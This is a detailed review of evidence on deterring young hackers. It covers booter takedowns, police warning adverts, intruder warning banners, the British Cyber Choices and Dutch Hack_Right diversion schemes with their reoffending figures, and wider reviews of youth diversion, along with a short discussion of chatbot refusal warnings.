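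Attacks were already growing by about 1 per cent a week, so a simple comparison of attacks before and after a takedown would understate its effect. If attacks stayed at 100,000 a week for ten weeks after a takedown, the comparison would show no effect, although the trend alone would have raised them to about 110,000.

An interrupted time series avoids this error by estimating what would have happened without the police action. Collier and colleagues fitted a model to weekly attack totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth, the time of year and the changing date of Easter. They measured how far the real totals fell below the model's and for how long. If the model predicts 100,000 attacks in a week and there are 68,000, the estimated effect is a fall of 32 per cent.

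A before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else reduced attacks at the same time. A quasi-experiment can help by adding a comparison group, even though the group is not chosen at random. For example, the National Crime Agency ran its search adverts only in the UK, so attacks on the United States give some idea of what would have happened without them. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the slope of the UK trend fell by 3.3, from 3.2 in 2017 to -0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose by 1.5, from 5.3 to 6.8. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, -4.8.

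Collier and colleagues looked for drops in attacks and then matched them to events. Their timeline for these three years includes a dozen arrests, sentences and closures, so an unrelated drop had roughly a one-in-six chance of starting in the two weeks after one of them. The five matches are unlikely to all be coincidences, but one could be.

### Arrests, sentences and closures

The table lists the five statistically significant drops in attacks. The last column multiplies the size of each drop by its duration, which gives the length of a complete halt that would have prevented the same number of attacks.

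| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| UK court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| US court sentences a co-author of Mirai, software for attacking with hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
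| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

Collier and colleagues call the FBI's operation the most effective by some margin, even though the drop after the Mirai sentence was larger. They put less weight on the Mirai result because other events may have disrupted the market around the same time, and because the effect varied a lot between countries.

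Harsher sentences did not bring larger drops in attacks. The 19-year-old in the vDOS case received a suspended sentence, and the Mirai co-author got six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. A British court gave two years' detention to the teenager whose program carried out 1.7 million attacks, but no significant drop followed.

The effect of arresting customers is harder to determine. In December 2016, police in 13 countries made 34 arrests and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects. They did so during the 13 weeks of reduced attacks after HackForums closed its booter section, so the arrests may have caused some of the reduction.

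### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, the FBI seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those operating. A second wave in May 2023 took down 11, most of them for the second time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could also see how visitors moved from one closed booter to another.

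Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half within 19 hours and most under almost the same name. But their new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, typically within two days.

Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave of takedowns cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for at most about six weeks, and that the second had no clear effect. The first estimate is uncertain because some of the fall may have been due to Christmas. In the Cambridge decoy data, their model implies a fall of 39 per cent after the takedowns and 37 per cent the previous Christmas, when there were none. In data from the network company NETSCOUT on the kind of attack that booters favour, the falls are 16 and 18 per cent respectively. Another set of decoys and the booters' own totals show no significant fall the previous Christmas, so the takedowns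 probably had some effect, though Vu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been smaller than the headline figures.

### Where the attackers go

Much of the recovery came from displacement, in which offenders move elsewhere instead of stopping. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. After the 2018 operation, one surviving booter ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

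Displacement can also be slow. Collier and colleagues found that a rush of new customers sometimes overwhelmed the smaller booters, which then stopped working properly.

Some of the apparent deterrence in the decoy data may be a change of technique. In the spring of 2019, the Cambridge decoys recorded little growth, but the booters' own totals kept rising. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which the decoys could not detect.

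Police action can provoke attacks too. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

A six-week reduction could still be worthwhile for teenagers. A 13-year-old who wants revenge after losing a game but cannot find a working booter over the Christmas holidays may have forgotten the grudge by February. But these studies count attacks rather than following individual customers, so they cannot show whether anyone stopped buying attacks permanently.

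### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on the UK stopped growing for seven or eight months, while they kept rising in most of the other countries Collier's team examined. In the University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure*, Collier compares the adverts to "a little tap on the shoulder" and says they might not work for people already involved. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that the agency ran similar adverts in 2020.

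The adverts may not explain all of the British result, because the agency was also visiting suspected offenders and running workshops during the same period. The result is also hard to interpret because Collier and colleagues counted attacks on the UK, not attacks by people in the UK. In leaked data from one booter, only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If the UK was similar, about half of the attacks on it came from people abroad who never saw the adverts. If those attacks kept growing, attacks by people in the UK must have fallen for the total to stay flat. That would be a larger effect than the one Collier and colleagues infer, which is that the adverts discouraged newcomers.

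Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether the result would hold elsewhere. They evaluated seven campaigns run in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022, comparing each with three or four European countries that had no campaign. Attacks fell by 36 per cent in Portugal and rose by 30 per cent during the second Dutch campaign. The other five estimates ranged from a fall of 27 per cent to a rise of 14 per cent, and none was statistically significant.

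Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the campaigns were not clearly effective. The individual estimates are too imprecise to show that adverts are useless. The Danish estimate, for example, is compatible with anything from a fall of about 52 per cent to a rise of about 12 per cent. The later campaigns also differed from the British one. Those outside the Netherlands covered other kinds of hacking as well, and Google cut the Norwegian one short for allegedly breaking its rules. I would still put more weight on seven mixed results than on one striking success.

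### Which message gets attention

The first Dutch campaign also tested wording. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) compared four adverts over 14 weeks in early 2021. Google rotated them among people who searched for terms such as "how to DDoS" (carry out a denial-of-service attack using many computers). The table shows how often people clicked an advert when it appeared at the top of the results.

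| Approach | Headline | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social | "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | 9.3% |
| Legal threat | "A DDoS attack is illegal" | 7.6% |
| Information | "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | 7.0% |
| Alternative | "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | 5.4% |

The social message did significantly better than the legal threat at attracting clicks, but clicks are a poor measure of deterrence. The legal threat's headline contains the whole warning, so someone who reads that an attack is illegal and gives up has no need to click. "Do you want to DDoS a game?" may also attract people who hope to find a tool for doing so.

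About 85 per cent of new visitors left the linked page immediately, whether it featured the police or a gaming company, so fewer than 500 people stayed. Moneva and Leukfeldt later found that attacks rose by about 6 per cent during the campaign, which could easily be chance. Because Google groups minors with users of unknown age, the test cannot show which message works best on teenagers.

### The school warning page

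The National Crime Agency has also tried warning pupils at school. When a pupil looks up a blocked cybercrime site, a page explains the Computer Misuse Act and links to the agency's Cyber Choices website, instead of just stating that access is blocked. ITPro's *NCA plots education drive to crack down on children exploring cyber crime* reports that a four-week trial in some schools produced a "significant reduction" in searches for booters. The agency then extended the page to more than 2,000 primary and secondary schools.

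This is weak evidence. ITPro gives no figures and mentions no comparison schools. In a small trial, searches could halve because one or two pupils lost interest. Pupils who saw the warning may also have realised that the school could see their searches and switched to their phones.

The idea is reasonable, because the page reaches children early and costs little. The agency could have tested it properly by introducing the page to the 2,000 schools in random order. Attacks on school networks would have been a better measure than searches.

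### Warnings to intruders

The criminologist David Maimon and colleagues tested whether a warning affects intruders who have already broken into a computer. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) describes two experiments, with 86 and 502 decoy computers, some of which showed intruders a warning. The warning made intrusions shorter, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately.

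Maimon, in *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, describes an experiment suggesting that a warning can backfire. Intruders tried to cover their tracks on 57 per cent of ordinary decoys and on 78 per cent of those with both a surveillance warning and visible monitoring software. Maimon describes this as 2.67 times more likely, but 2.67 is the ratio of the odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 1.4.

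In the other test, decoys averaged 4.3 intrusions when an administrator seemed to be logged in and 18.5 when nobody did. An ordinary user's presence did not reduce the number. An administrator can notice an intruder and act at once, so this is some of the best evidence that the risk of getting caught matters.

It is unclear how many of the intruders were human. Moneva and colleagues say the most important criticism of such experiments is that they mainly recorded automated programs, which cannot feel guilt or fear. The administrator result could partly hold even if the intruders were programs, because a cautious hacker may write a program that leaves when it detects an administrator. Moneva and colleagues also say that a more recent study has cast doubt on the finding about shorter intrusions.

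### Certainty, severity, information or inconvenience

Harsher punishment is the deterrent with the least evidence behind it. In Collier's study, court sentences had no consistent effect, and severe sentences worked no better than mild ones. This fits the wider research on deterring children.

The certainty of getting caught seems to influence offenders, though it may only change whom they attack. In *Rational Choice on a Hacker Forum*, Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues posted fake adverts for stolen account details on a hacker forum, and the adverts that warned of monitoring got fewer views. As with Maimon's administrator, the risk applied to one target, and a hacker could choose another.

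Making a whole market feel risky is harder. Police arrested or interviewed 135 people in December 2016. That would be under 1 per cent of 20,000 booter customers, and vDOS alone had tens of thousands of registered users. Customers seem not to have worried much, since only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through services that hide a user's IP address.

The National Crime Agency tried to increase perceived risk by setting up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them. These sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, but interest faded within about a week of the peak. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that they served a larger purpose by making customers suspect that any booter might be run by the police. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on HackForums than five years earlier, but they could not separate the fake sites'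 effect on attacks from that of the takedowns.

Telling people that attacks are illegal may have worked in 2018 because many did not know. By 2023, Vu and colleagues found little sign on HackForums that people still believed attacks were legal. The later adverts achieved less, perhaps partly because the message had already reached most potential customers, though it could still be new to a 12-year-old.

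Inconvenience probably explains more of the results than the other three explanations. The longest drop followed the closure of HackForums' booter section, which made booters harder to find and compare but did not threaten customers. Several arrests earlier that autumn may have contributed, but a small obstacle would plausibly stop the many teenagers who act on impulse. Inconvenience would also explain why the effect fades once working booters are easy to find again.

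### What carries over to AI

Takedowns and search adverts remain relevant to booters, because AI gives teenagers little reason to stop using booters. Both measures are less useful against a teenager who gets help with a break-in from a general chatbot. Police cannot seize the chatbot without cutting off millions of lawful users, and the teenager does not have to search for a telltale word such as "booter" that would trigger an advert.

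The AI company can, however, put a warning inside the conversation. When a chatbot refuses to help with an attack, it could explain that the act is illegal and suggest a lawful way to practise. The warning would be much like the school page, but based on more context about what the person is trying to do.

None of the field tests above tried this. The closest is an experiment that Moneva and Leukfeldt cite, in which some warnings halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography website. Those users were curious and had not yet put in much effort, like a teenager asking a chatbot a first question about hacking. A warning would probably have less effect on someone who has already spent three evenings trying to hack into a system.

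AI companies could test such warnings much more rigorously than police have tested adverts. They could randomly vary the wording of refusals and measure how many users rephrase the request or try again within a week. If 30 per cent try again after a plain refusal, a test with about 3,500 users in each group would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 27 per cent, and a large company could probably find that many users quickly. The main weakness would be displacement, because the company could not see whether users had stopped or gone to a competitor.

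Companies should be careful with warnings about monitoring. The intruders in Maimon's study covered their tracks more often when they knew someone was watching, and a teenager who gets a similar message might switch to an open-weight model. A message about the law or the harm to victims gives less reason to hide and may work better, but that is a guess the same experiment could test.

Once someone has downloaded a model, police and the model's maker have no reliable way to show that person a warning or withdraw the tool. They could ask hosting sites to remove models modified for crime, which would make those models harder to find, as happened with booters on HackForums. But copies already downloaded would keep working, whereas a seized booter goes offline for a while.

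Police could more easily disrupt "dark AI" services, which have websites and customers, as booters do. Beginners on the forums often asked for free access, so a few fake services that display a warning might reach them.

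## Diversion programmes for young hackers

British and Dutch police run two of the best-known schemes for steering young hackers away from crime. Both warn participants about the law and help them use their computing skills legally. Few people referred to the British scheme have a proven hacking offence afterwards, but nobody has compared them with similar teenagers who did not take part. The Dutch scheme had completed only 25 cases by April 2022, and nobody appears to have published a reoffending rate for it.

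### A referral to Cyber Choices

The National Crime Agency coordinates the British scheme, Cyber Choices, and regional and local police teams deliver it. Anyone can refer someone, and taking part is voluntary. According to London's Metropolitan Police, referrals often come from parents, teachers, social workers and police officers. The scheme has no age limit, according to a Cyber Choices flyer for parents (July 2026). Computing at School's *Cyber Choices Student Referral* notes that the scheme appears in the government's safeguarding guidance for schools.

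Derbyshire County Council's *Derby and Derbyshire Cyber Choices Toolkit* (2023) describes how a referral works in one county. The person making the referral first talks to the teenager and the parents. Regional police then check whether they already know the teenager, assess the risk from their records and assign an officer. The officer obtains the parents' written consent and meets the teenager, often at school, with another adult present. They discuss the teenager's equipment, skills, usernames and online contacts, and how much the teenager knows about the Computer Misuse Act. They agree a plan, and the teenager, the parents and the officer sign conditions for taking part.

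The officer delivers most of the programme, which covers the law, victims, ethics, peer pressure and careers. It can also include coding clubs, security puzzles or a licence for a training platform. In one of the toolkit's examples, a seven-year-old boy lost money in an online game to a friend who had his password. The boy learned from YouTube how to guess passwords and took money from other children's accounts. An officer helped his mother set up controls at home, met the boy at school, visited them both again and gave him simple computing activities.

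There is no set number of sessions. The officer reviews the risk regularly, agrees with a sergeant and the family when to stop, and then makes a final assessment of how the teenager's behaviour has changed. Because completion depends on an officer's judgement, one child might finish after two conversations and another after months of mentoring.

### Letters, visits and workshops

Police also contact suspects nobody has referred, usually because their names appear in the records of a booter or a seller of hacking tools. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) describes three approaches, which officers often combine.

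The lightest intervention is a cease-and-desist letter, which tells the recipient to stop a particular activity or risk prosecution. According to Derbyshire County Council, prosecutors can later use the letter as evidence that the person ignored a warning. The second is a cease-and-desist visit, in which officers discuss the suspected offence, the law and legal uses of the person's skills, and mention that the person could go to prison or lose their computers. The third is a voluntary full-day workshop where police and security companies talk about the law, training and jobs. Young participants must bring a parent or carer, who gets separate advice.

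In 2014 police visited 80 buyers of Blackshades, a program for taking control of other people's computers, and sent letters and emails to many more. The following year they visited 28 customers of a booter, a paid service for knocking websites offline. The customers' average age was 19.

### Hack_Right in the Netherlands

Hack_Right is for people who have already committed a cyber-dependent crime. Dutch ministers set out the entry rules in written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Participants had to be 12 to 24 at the time of the offence, with exceptions up to 30. They also had to admit at least part of the offence, have no earlier conviction for a cyber offence, have some affinity with computing and be motivated to take part. By February 2023, the general upper age limit was 30 (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

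A short version of the Dutch programme runs through Halt, an organisation that deals with young offenders outside court. A longer version can form part of a community sentence or a condition of probation, so whether an offender finishes it has legal consequences. British police, by contrast, simply invite people to join their programme. Computer Weekly's *Young Dutch cyber criminals get re-education rather than jail time* reports that young offenders work with companies' IT departments. There they learn about ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on what they did, according to *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (2023).

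As part of its ordinary procedure, Halt also does some restorative work. It involves the parents, arranges an apology or other amends and, where relevant, helps settle compensation with the victim. WODC (2026) found that Halt finished at least 80 per cent of its cases within 100 days in every year from 2020 to 2024. That figure covers every kind of offence, so it gives only a rough idea of how long the short version of Hack_Right takes.

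Very few people have been through Hack_Right. Only 25 cases were completed between 2019 and April 2022, and some of those involved adults. By comparison, police registered 464 minors as cybercrime suspects between 2018 and November 2022. In 2023 the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer that use of the scheme was still very limited. She said this was because police and prosecutors had other priorities, some organisations did not know enough about the scheme, and some suspects did not meet the criteria.

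### Teenagers who do not fit

The schemes are designed mainly for teenagers with technical talent, but AI may increase the number of offenders who have none. Hack_Right requires an affinity with computing. Derbyshire's toolkit is for referring vulnerable people with high technical ability and people who are already close to committing cybercrime. A teenager who gets an AI agent to break into a school network would fit the second group, but the offer of a career in security would be less convincing, and the teenager might first need to learn what the agent did.

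The main British and Dutch programmes for young computer offenders do not cover pupils who make sexual deepfakes, because their offences are cyber-enabled. AI has probably reduced the skill required for this offence more than for any other. Derbyshire County Council tells professionals to handle sexual images made by young people through ordinary safeguarding procedures.

Both schemes also depend on someone noticing the teenager, which AI may make harder. The Metropolitan Police team cannot work with anyone under investigation for cybercrime until the case ends, which can add a long delay, as happened in the Transport for London case.

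### The National Crime Agency's results

In January 2026 the National Crime Agency published the first reoffending figures for the whole programme, which police call Cyber Prevent. Its analysts searched the Police National Computer for offences up to September 2025 by anyone referred between December 2017 and April 2025. After they removed records they could not match reliably, 1,041 people remained, 842 of whom were under 18 when referred.

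| Group and outcome | People | With a proven offence after referral | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Agency's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, Computer Misuse Act offences | 1,041 | 6 | 0.58% (0.3 to 1.3) | 1.14% |
| Juveniles, any offence | 842 | 127 | 15.1% (12.8 to 17.7) | 32.9% |
| Adults, any offence | 199 | 17 | 8.5% (5.4 to 13.3) | 25.8% |

The 1.14 per cent benchmark is the Millennium Cohort figure for persistent cyber offending, and the other two are national one-year rates of proven reoffending. The agency reports that participants committed new cyber-dependent offences at about half the benchmark rate and new offences of any kind at less than half.

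### Chance, hidden offences and the wrong comparison group

Chance is the smallest problem with this comparison. The confidence interval for hacking offences includes the benchmark, so the data do not rule out a true rate of 1.14 per cent. At that rate, about 12 of the 1,041 people would be expected to have a proven offence, and a count of six or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 20. This is weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

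The bigger difficulty is that the programme's 0.58 per cent reoffending rate comes from police records, while the 1.14 per cent benchmark comes from what teenagers admitted in a survey. If police recorded only one in ten of the participants who hacked again, the true rate would be about 5.8 per cent, five times the benchmark.

The figure of one in ten may be too high. The Netherlands has roughly 1.2 million people aged 12 to 17. If 7 per cent of them commit a cyber-dependent offence each year, as the Dutch national survey suggests, that is about 84,000 offenders. The 464 registered suspects average fewer than 100 a year. Police records miss nearly all minor hacking, though most of these offences were trivial and nobody would expect the police to pursue them all.

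The agency's earlier assessment, from 2022, also suggests that the reoffending rate depends on how it is measured, because 12 per cent of the young denial-of-service attackers it covered went on to more serious computer crime. The two groups differ, but a twentyfold gap between their rates is hard to explain unless the assessment counted many acts that never became proven offences.

One difference between the groups biases the comparison against the programme. Most teenagers in the Millennium Cohort never hacked anything, while people referred to Cyber Choices had given somebody a reason to worry, so one would expect a higher rate of hacking among them. The agency is right to call the benchmark demanding in this respect. The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

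Both figures for juveniles come from official records, so comparing them avoids the survey problem, but the comparison group is wrong. The national reoffending rate of 32.9 per cent covers children who had already received a formal outcome such as a caution or sentence. Cyber Choices takes children whom a teacher or parent is worried about, including some under 10, who are too young to prosecute. For a child with no earlier offence, what the agency counts as "reoffending" is a first proven offence.

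A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a quarter of the juveniles had already received a caution or sentence, and that 33 per cent of them reoffended, which is the national rate. Suppose also that 9 per cent of the others went on to a first proven offence. Even if the programme had no effect, the overall rate would be 15 per cent, the same as the agency found.

The risk of reoffending varied widely within the group, according to the agency's breakdown. Of the 28 people with a record of common assault before their referral, 57 per cent had a proven offence afterwards, compared with 13 per cent of everyone else. The rate was 10 per cent for children under 14, who made up nearly a third of the juveniles, and 19 per cent for those aged 14 or 15. A group with many young children and few violent offenders would compare well with the national figure even if the programme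 had no effect.

### The agency's defence of its figures

The National Crime Agency fairly points out that it followed most people for longer than the one year used in the national statistics, giving them more time to reoffend. If referrals arrived at a steady rate, the average follow-up was about four years, and only about 8 per cent of people were followed for less than one. A reoffending rate of 15 per cent over an average of four years is low compared with a one-year benchmark.

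Longer follow-up cannot correct for differences between the groups being compared. It also helps less with hacking, because hacking cases can take years to prove. The Ministry of Justice allows six extra months for offences committed late in the follow-up period to reach a conclusion, but the agency did not. A teenager who broke into a company's systems in early 2025 might well still have had a clean record that September.

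The agency states that "no causal claims are made" and lists the lack of a comparison group among the evaluation's limitations. It is less careful elsewhere in the evaluation, where it calls a favourable gap a "lower-bound indication of effectiveness" and says that the programme's success is "likely higher" than the hacking figure suggests. Both statements rest on the assumption that the programme caused at least some of the gap.

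The figures are still useful for planning. Of the 144 people with a proven offence after referral, 138 had none under the Computer Misuse Act. This is partly because police find it easier to prove an assault than a hack, but many of the young people in this programme for young hackers also committed ordinary crimes. The agency suggests that those with a history of violence might benefit from help with impulse control, and that those who hack for money may need a separate track.

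It is harder to tell from the figures which parts of Cyber Choices might work. For some early referrals, the agency assumed, without confirmation, that someone had delivered the programme. It also did not consistently link results to how much help each person received.

### What people said after a warning or workshop

Bada and colleagues tried to find out about offences that police records miss. In early 2020 they surveyed people who had received a letter, visit or workshop since March 2018. The National Crime Agency posted 182 invitations for them, each with the offer of a free T-shirt. They received 31 responses, but two of the survey links had been shared, and only 23 responses came from separate, invited people, a response rate of about 13 per cent. Eight of the 23 were aged 12 to 17, and one was over 45.

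Respondents rated how often they had done 13 kinds of "harmful online activity", or anything similar, before and after the police contacted them. The average total score fell from 6.9 to well under 1, a statistically significant drop, and nobody reported doing more than before.

That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Police contact people after a period of offending, and many of them would have offended less afterwards anyway. Six respondents gave reasons for stopping that were unrelated to the police or came before the contact, such as growing up or giving up online games. One said he had stopped years before officers visited him. Three others directly credited the police, and seven mentioned things that the interventions teach, such as the harm to victims. People who were still hacking may also have been less willing to answer a letter forwarded by the National Crime Agency.

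Even in this probably well-behaved group, six of the 20 people who answered the question admitted to at least one of the activities afterwards. Not all of the activities were crimes, as the list included cheating in games and sending abusive messages. But the gap between this 30 per cent and the agency's 0.58 per cent shows that the measured rate depends heavily on whether researchers ask people or check police records.

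The survey showed no advantage for workshops. After the interventions, the 12 people who had attended one had an average score of 0.5, and the others had 0.6. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.963), but with about ten people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only a very large difference. Ten of the 12 had also received a police visit, so the comparison was largely between a visit plus a workshop and a visit alone. Officers also said they chose whom to invite partly by how serious the offending seemed.

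Fear of getting caught did not seem to explain who stopped offending. About half the respondents said the intervention made them feel more likely to be caught, but those who thought detection likely reported, if anything, slightly more offending than the others. Expecting severe punishment made no visible difference either. With about 20 respondents, the survey cannot rule out a deterrent effect, but it does not support the idea that visits work by frightening people.

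Information is a more promising explanation. Before any contact, 13 of 22 respondents knew little or nothing about the Computer Misuse Act. After a first police visit, 16 of 20 said they were fairly or very aware of it, as did all ten who answered the same question about the workshop. Since the workshop, two people had entered legal hacking competitions, one had begun an apprenticeship, one had found a full-time job and one had taken online training. Some might have done so without the workshop.

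Most respondents also felt fairly treated, and 18 of the 19 who answered said officers had listened to them. The survey found no sign of the harm that labelling theory predicts, though anyone who resented the police had little reason to reply.

### What the Dutch evaluations covered

Research on Hack_Right has mostly examined how the scheme works in practice. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* describes an evaluation of the first 14 pilots, completed in 2021. The researchers interviewed 28 people who had developed the programme, referred participants to it, run it or taken part in it. The programme's content differed for each participant. The people running the pilots were generally satisfied, while the participants tended to be more critical.

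The resulting journal article concludes that the scheme's theoretical basis and its programme integrity (how consistently staff deliver it as designed) both need more work. This is difficult partly because researchers know little about which factors lead people into cybercrime, and therefore which ones treatment should target. If 14 people get 14 different programmes, even a good result would not show what to repeat, though tailoring a placement to a particular teenager may be sensible.

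In April 2022 the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer that there were no figures on reoffending by people who had carried out denial-of-service attacks, and that she knew of no ongoing research on reoffending after cybercrime. A broader evaluation of Halt for 12- to 18-year-olds runs from 2023 to 2028. Its first result, which the government sent to parliament with the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), covers only the number and type of cases.

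Dutch police have also developed a one-day event for 12- to 25-year-olds who are interested in computing and sometimes cross legal boundaries online. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path* describes an evaluation of three pilots that examined whether the organisers ran the event as planned, rather than whether it was effective. The Trimbos Institute's *Adviesrapport effectieve preventie van jeugdcriminaliteit* (2026) notes that many Dutch crime prevention programmes try to make young people aware of the risks of crime, and that most of these have never been tested for effectiveness.

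### A trial that could settle the question

Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial. A good one would start with 12- to 17-year-olds whom police suspect of a computer offence and would normally deal with outside court. After families agreed to take part, researchers would randomly assign half the teenagers to a cease-and-desist visit and half to the same visit followed by the full Cyber Choices programme. Every teenager would receive a warning, and officers would act on safeguarding concerns in both groups. Researchers would analyse all the teenagers in the groups they were first assigned to, including those who dropped out.

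The size of the trial depends heavily on what it measures. The table shows how many teenagers each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given improvement.

| Outcome | Fall to detect | Teenagers per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proven hacking offence | 1.14% to 0.58% | about 4,300 |
| Any proven offence | 15% to 13%, roughly the usual effect of youth diversion | about 4,700 |
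| Any proven offence | 20% to 15% | about 900 |
| Self-reported computer offence | 30% to 20% | about 290 |

Cyber Choices received about 114 juvenile referrals a year over the period the agency studied. At that rate, a trial that relied on proven hacking offences would take about 75 years to recruit enough people. The main outcome should therefore be self-reported offences over the following year. If 70 per cent of the teenagers answered the final survey, the trial would need to recruit about 830, which would take a little over seven years. The Dutch and Australian police run similar workshops, and a joint trial with them would be quicker.

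The 30 per cent starting point comes from only 20 people, so a pilot should check it first. If the true figure were 15 per cent and the programme cut it to 10, each group would need about 680 replies. Getting 70 per cent to reply would also be difficult. The Cambridge survey had a response rate of 13 per cent, and another study that the researchers cite reached 21 per cent by offering a €50 voucher. Collecting contact details at the start and paying participants for each completed survey would help.

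A university should run the survey and not share the answers with the police. Even then, a teenager who has spent months with a friendly officer might be more reluctant to admit to hacking than one who met an officer once, which would make the programme look better than it is. Researchers could check large differences between the two groups against police records. The survey should also ask whether teenagers used AI in any offence, because most of the people in the agency's figures were referred before AI agents were widely available.

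Police could test letters much sooner. When they seize a booter, they may obtain records of thousands of customers, far more than they can visit. They could send letters to a randomly chosen half of those they can identify, and then count how many from each half appear in the records of the next booter they seize. If 10 per cent of customers without a letter reappeared, about 3,200 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 8 per cent. The main weakness is that some customers may respond to a letter by using a new name and email address instead of stopping, so the researchers would also need to match payment details where they could.

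## Trials and reviews of youth diversion in general

Evaluations of programmes for young hackers lack comparison groups, but these are common in research on youth crime in general. On average, teenagers kept out of court after a minor offence reoffend a little less than those who go to court. It is much less clear whether a programme achieves more than a short conversation, and in a British trial published in 2026 it did not seem to.

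### Four reviews of diversion

Two reviews from September 2025 divide diversion into informal and formal. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, announced the reviews and explained the difference in *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, global review finds*. Informal diversion leaves the child without a criminal record and may involve an apology to the victim or a course on drugs. Formal diversion includes youth cautions, for which the child must admit the offence. Some cautions carry conditions, and a child who breaks them can face prosecution.

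*Informal approaches to Pre-court diversion* (Keenan, Hedges and colleagues, 2025) estimates from nine studies that informal diversion cuts reoffending by 30 per cent. The nearly 6,000 children cited for this result in the announcement are the total for all 11 studies in the review, including two that did not measure offending. *Formal Approaches to Pre-Court Diversion* (Mallion, Hedges and colleagues, 2025) estimates that formal diversion cuts reoffending by 14 per cent, based on 35 studies and almost 100,000 children.

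Two older reviews come from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018), in *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, covered police-led schemes. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, included only randomised trials, which together involved 7,304 juveniles.

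To put the four results in the table on the same scale, I assumed that half of the teenagers who go to court reoffend. For the last row, I converted the reviewers' average effect.

| Review | Alternative to court | Studies | Randomised | Reoffending, against 50% after court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keenan and colleagues | Informal diversion | 9 | 4 | 35% |
| Mallion and colleagues | Formal diversion | 35 | 10 | 43% |
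| Wilson and colleagues | Police-led diversion | 19 | 13 | 44% |
| Petrosino and colleagues | Any diversion before a finding of guilt | 29 | 29 | about 45% |

The reviews agree partly because they share studies. An American experiment from 1985, for example, is in three of the four.

### How many reoffenders diversion prevents

A percentage cut in reoffending can sound larger than it is. If 33 per cent of a group would reoffend after going to court, about the national rate for children in England and Wales, a 14 per cent cut would lower that to about 28 per cent, or one fewer reoffender for every 22 young people diverted. Of those 22, about 15 would not have reoffended even after going to court, and six would reoffend despite the diversion. A 30 per cent cut would prevent about one in ten of those diverted from reoffending.

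These calculations assume the same percentage cut at every level of risk. The two 2025 reviews instead hold the odds ratio constant, which makes the percentage cut larger when fewer people would have reoffended. Their method gives about one in 17 and one in eight. The difference between the methods is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Diversion also prevents less crime when the young people were already unlikely to reoffend. The National Crime Agency found a reoffending rate of 15 per cent among juveniles referred to Cyber Choices. At that rate, a relative cut of 14 per cent would keep only about one young person in 48 from reoffending.

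An effect this small can still justify diversion if court costs more. Petrosino and colleagues argue that even if the choice between them had no effect on crime, the cheaper option would be better, and that is nearly always diversion. Mallion and colleagues found mixed evidence on cost, almost all of it more than ten years old.

### How far to trust the averages

Most of the studies of formal diversion were not randomised, so police or prosecutors chose whom to divert. They presumably chose teenagers they expected to do well, which would make diversion look more effective than it is. Wilson and colleagues report that even in a randomised trial in New York, officers steered low-risk offenders towards diversion and higher-risk ones towards court until the researchers noticed.

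Statistical adjustment for offence and criminal record may not remove this bias. In London, White children received diversion in 59.5 per cent of cases and Black children in 50.7 per cent. The Youth Endowment Fund reports that a gap remained after adjusting for the type and severity of the offence and for earlier arrests, so something other than these factors was influencing the decisions.

Wilson's team addressed this problem by separately analysing 17 randomised comparisons with no sign of failed randomisation or heavy dropout. In these, diversion reduced reoffending from 50 to about 45 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 43 to 47. This is probably the most reliable figure in the four reviews. If 33 per cent would otherwise reoffend, the same effect means about one fewer reoffender for every 22 young people diverted.

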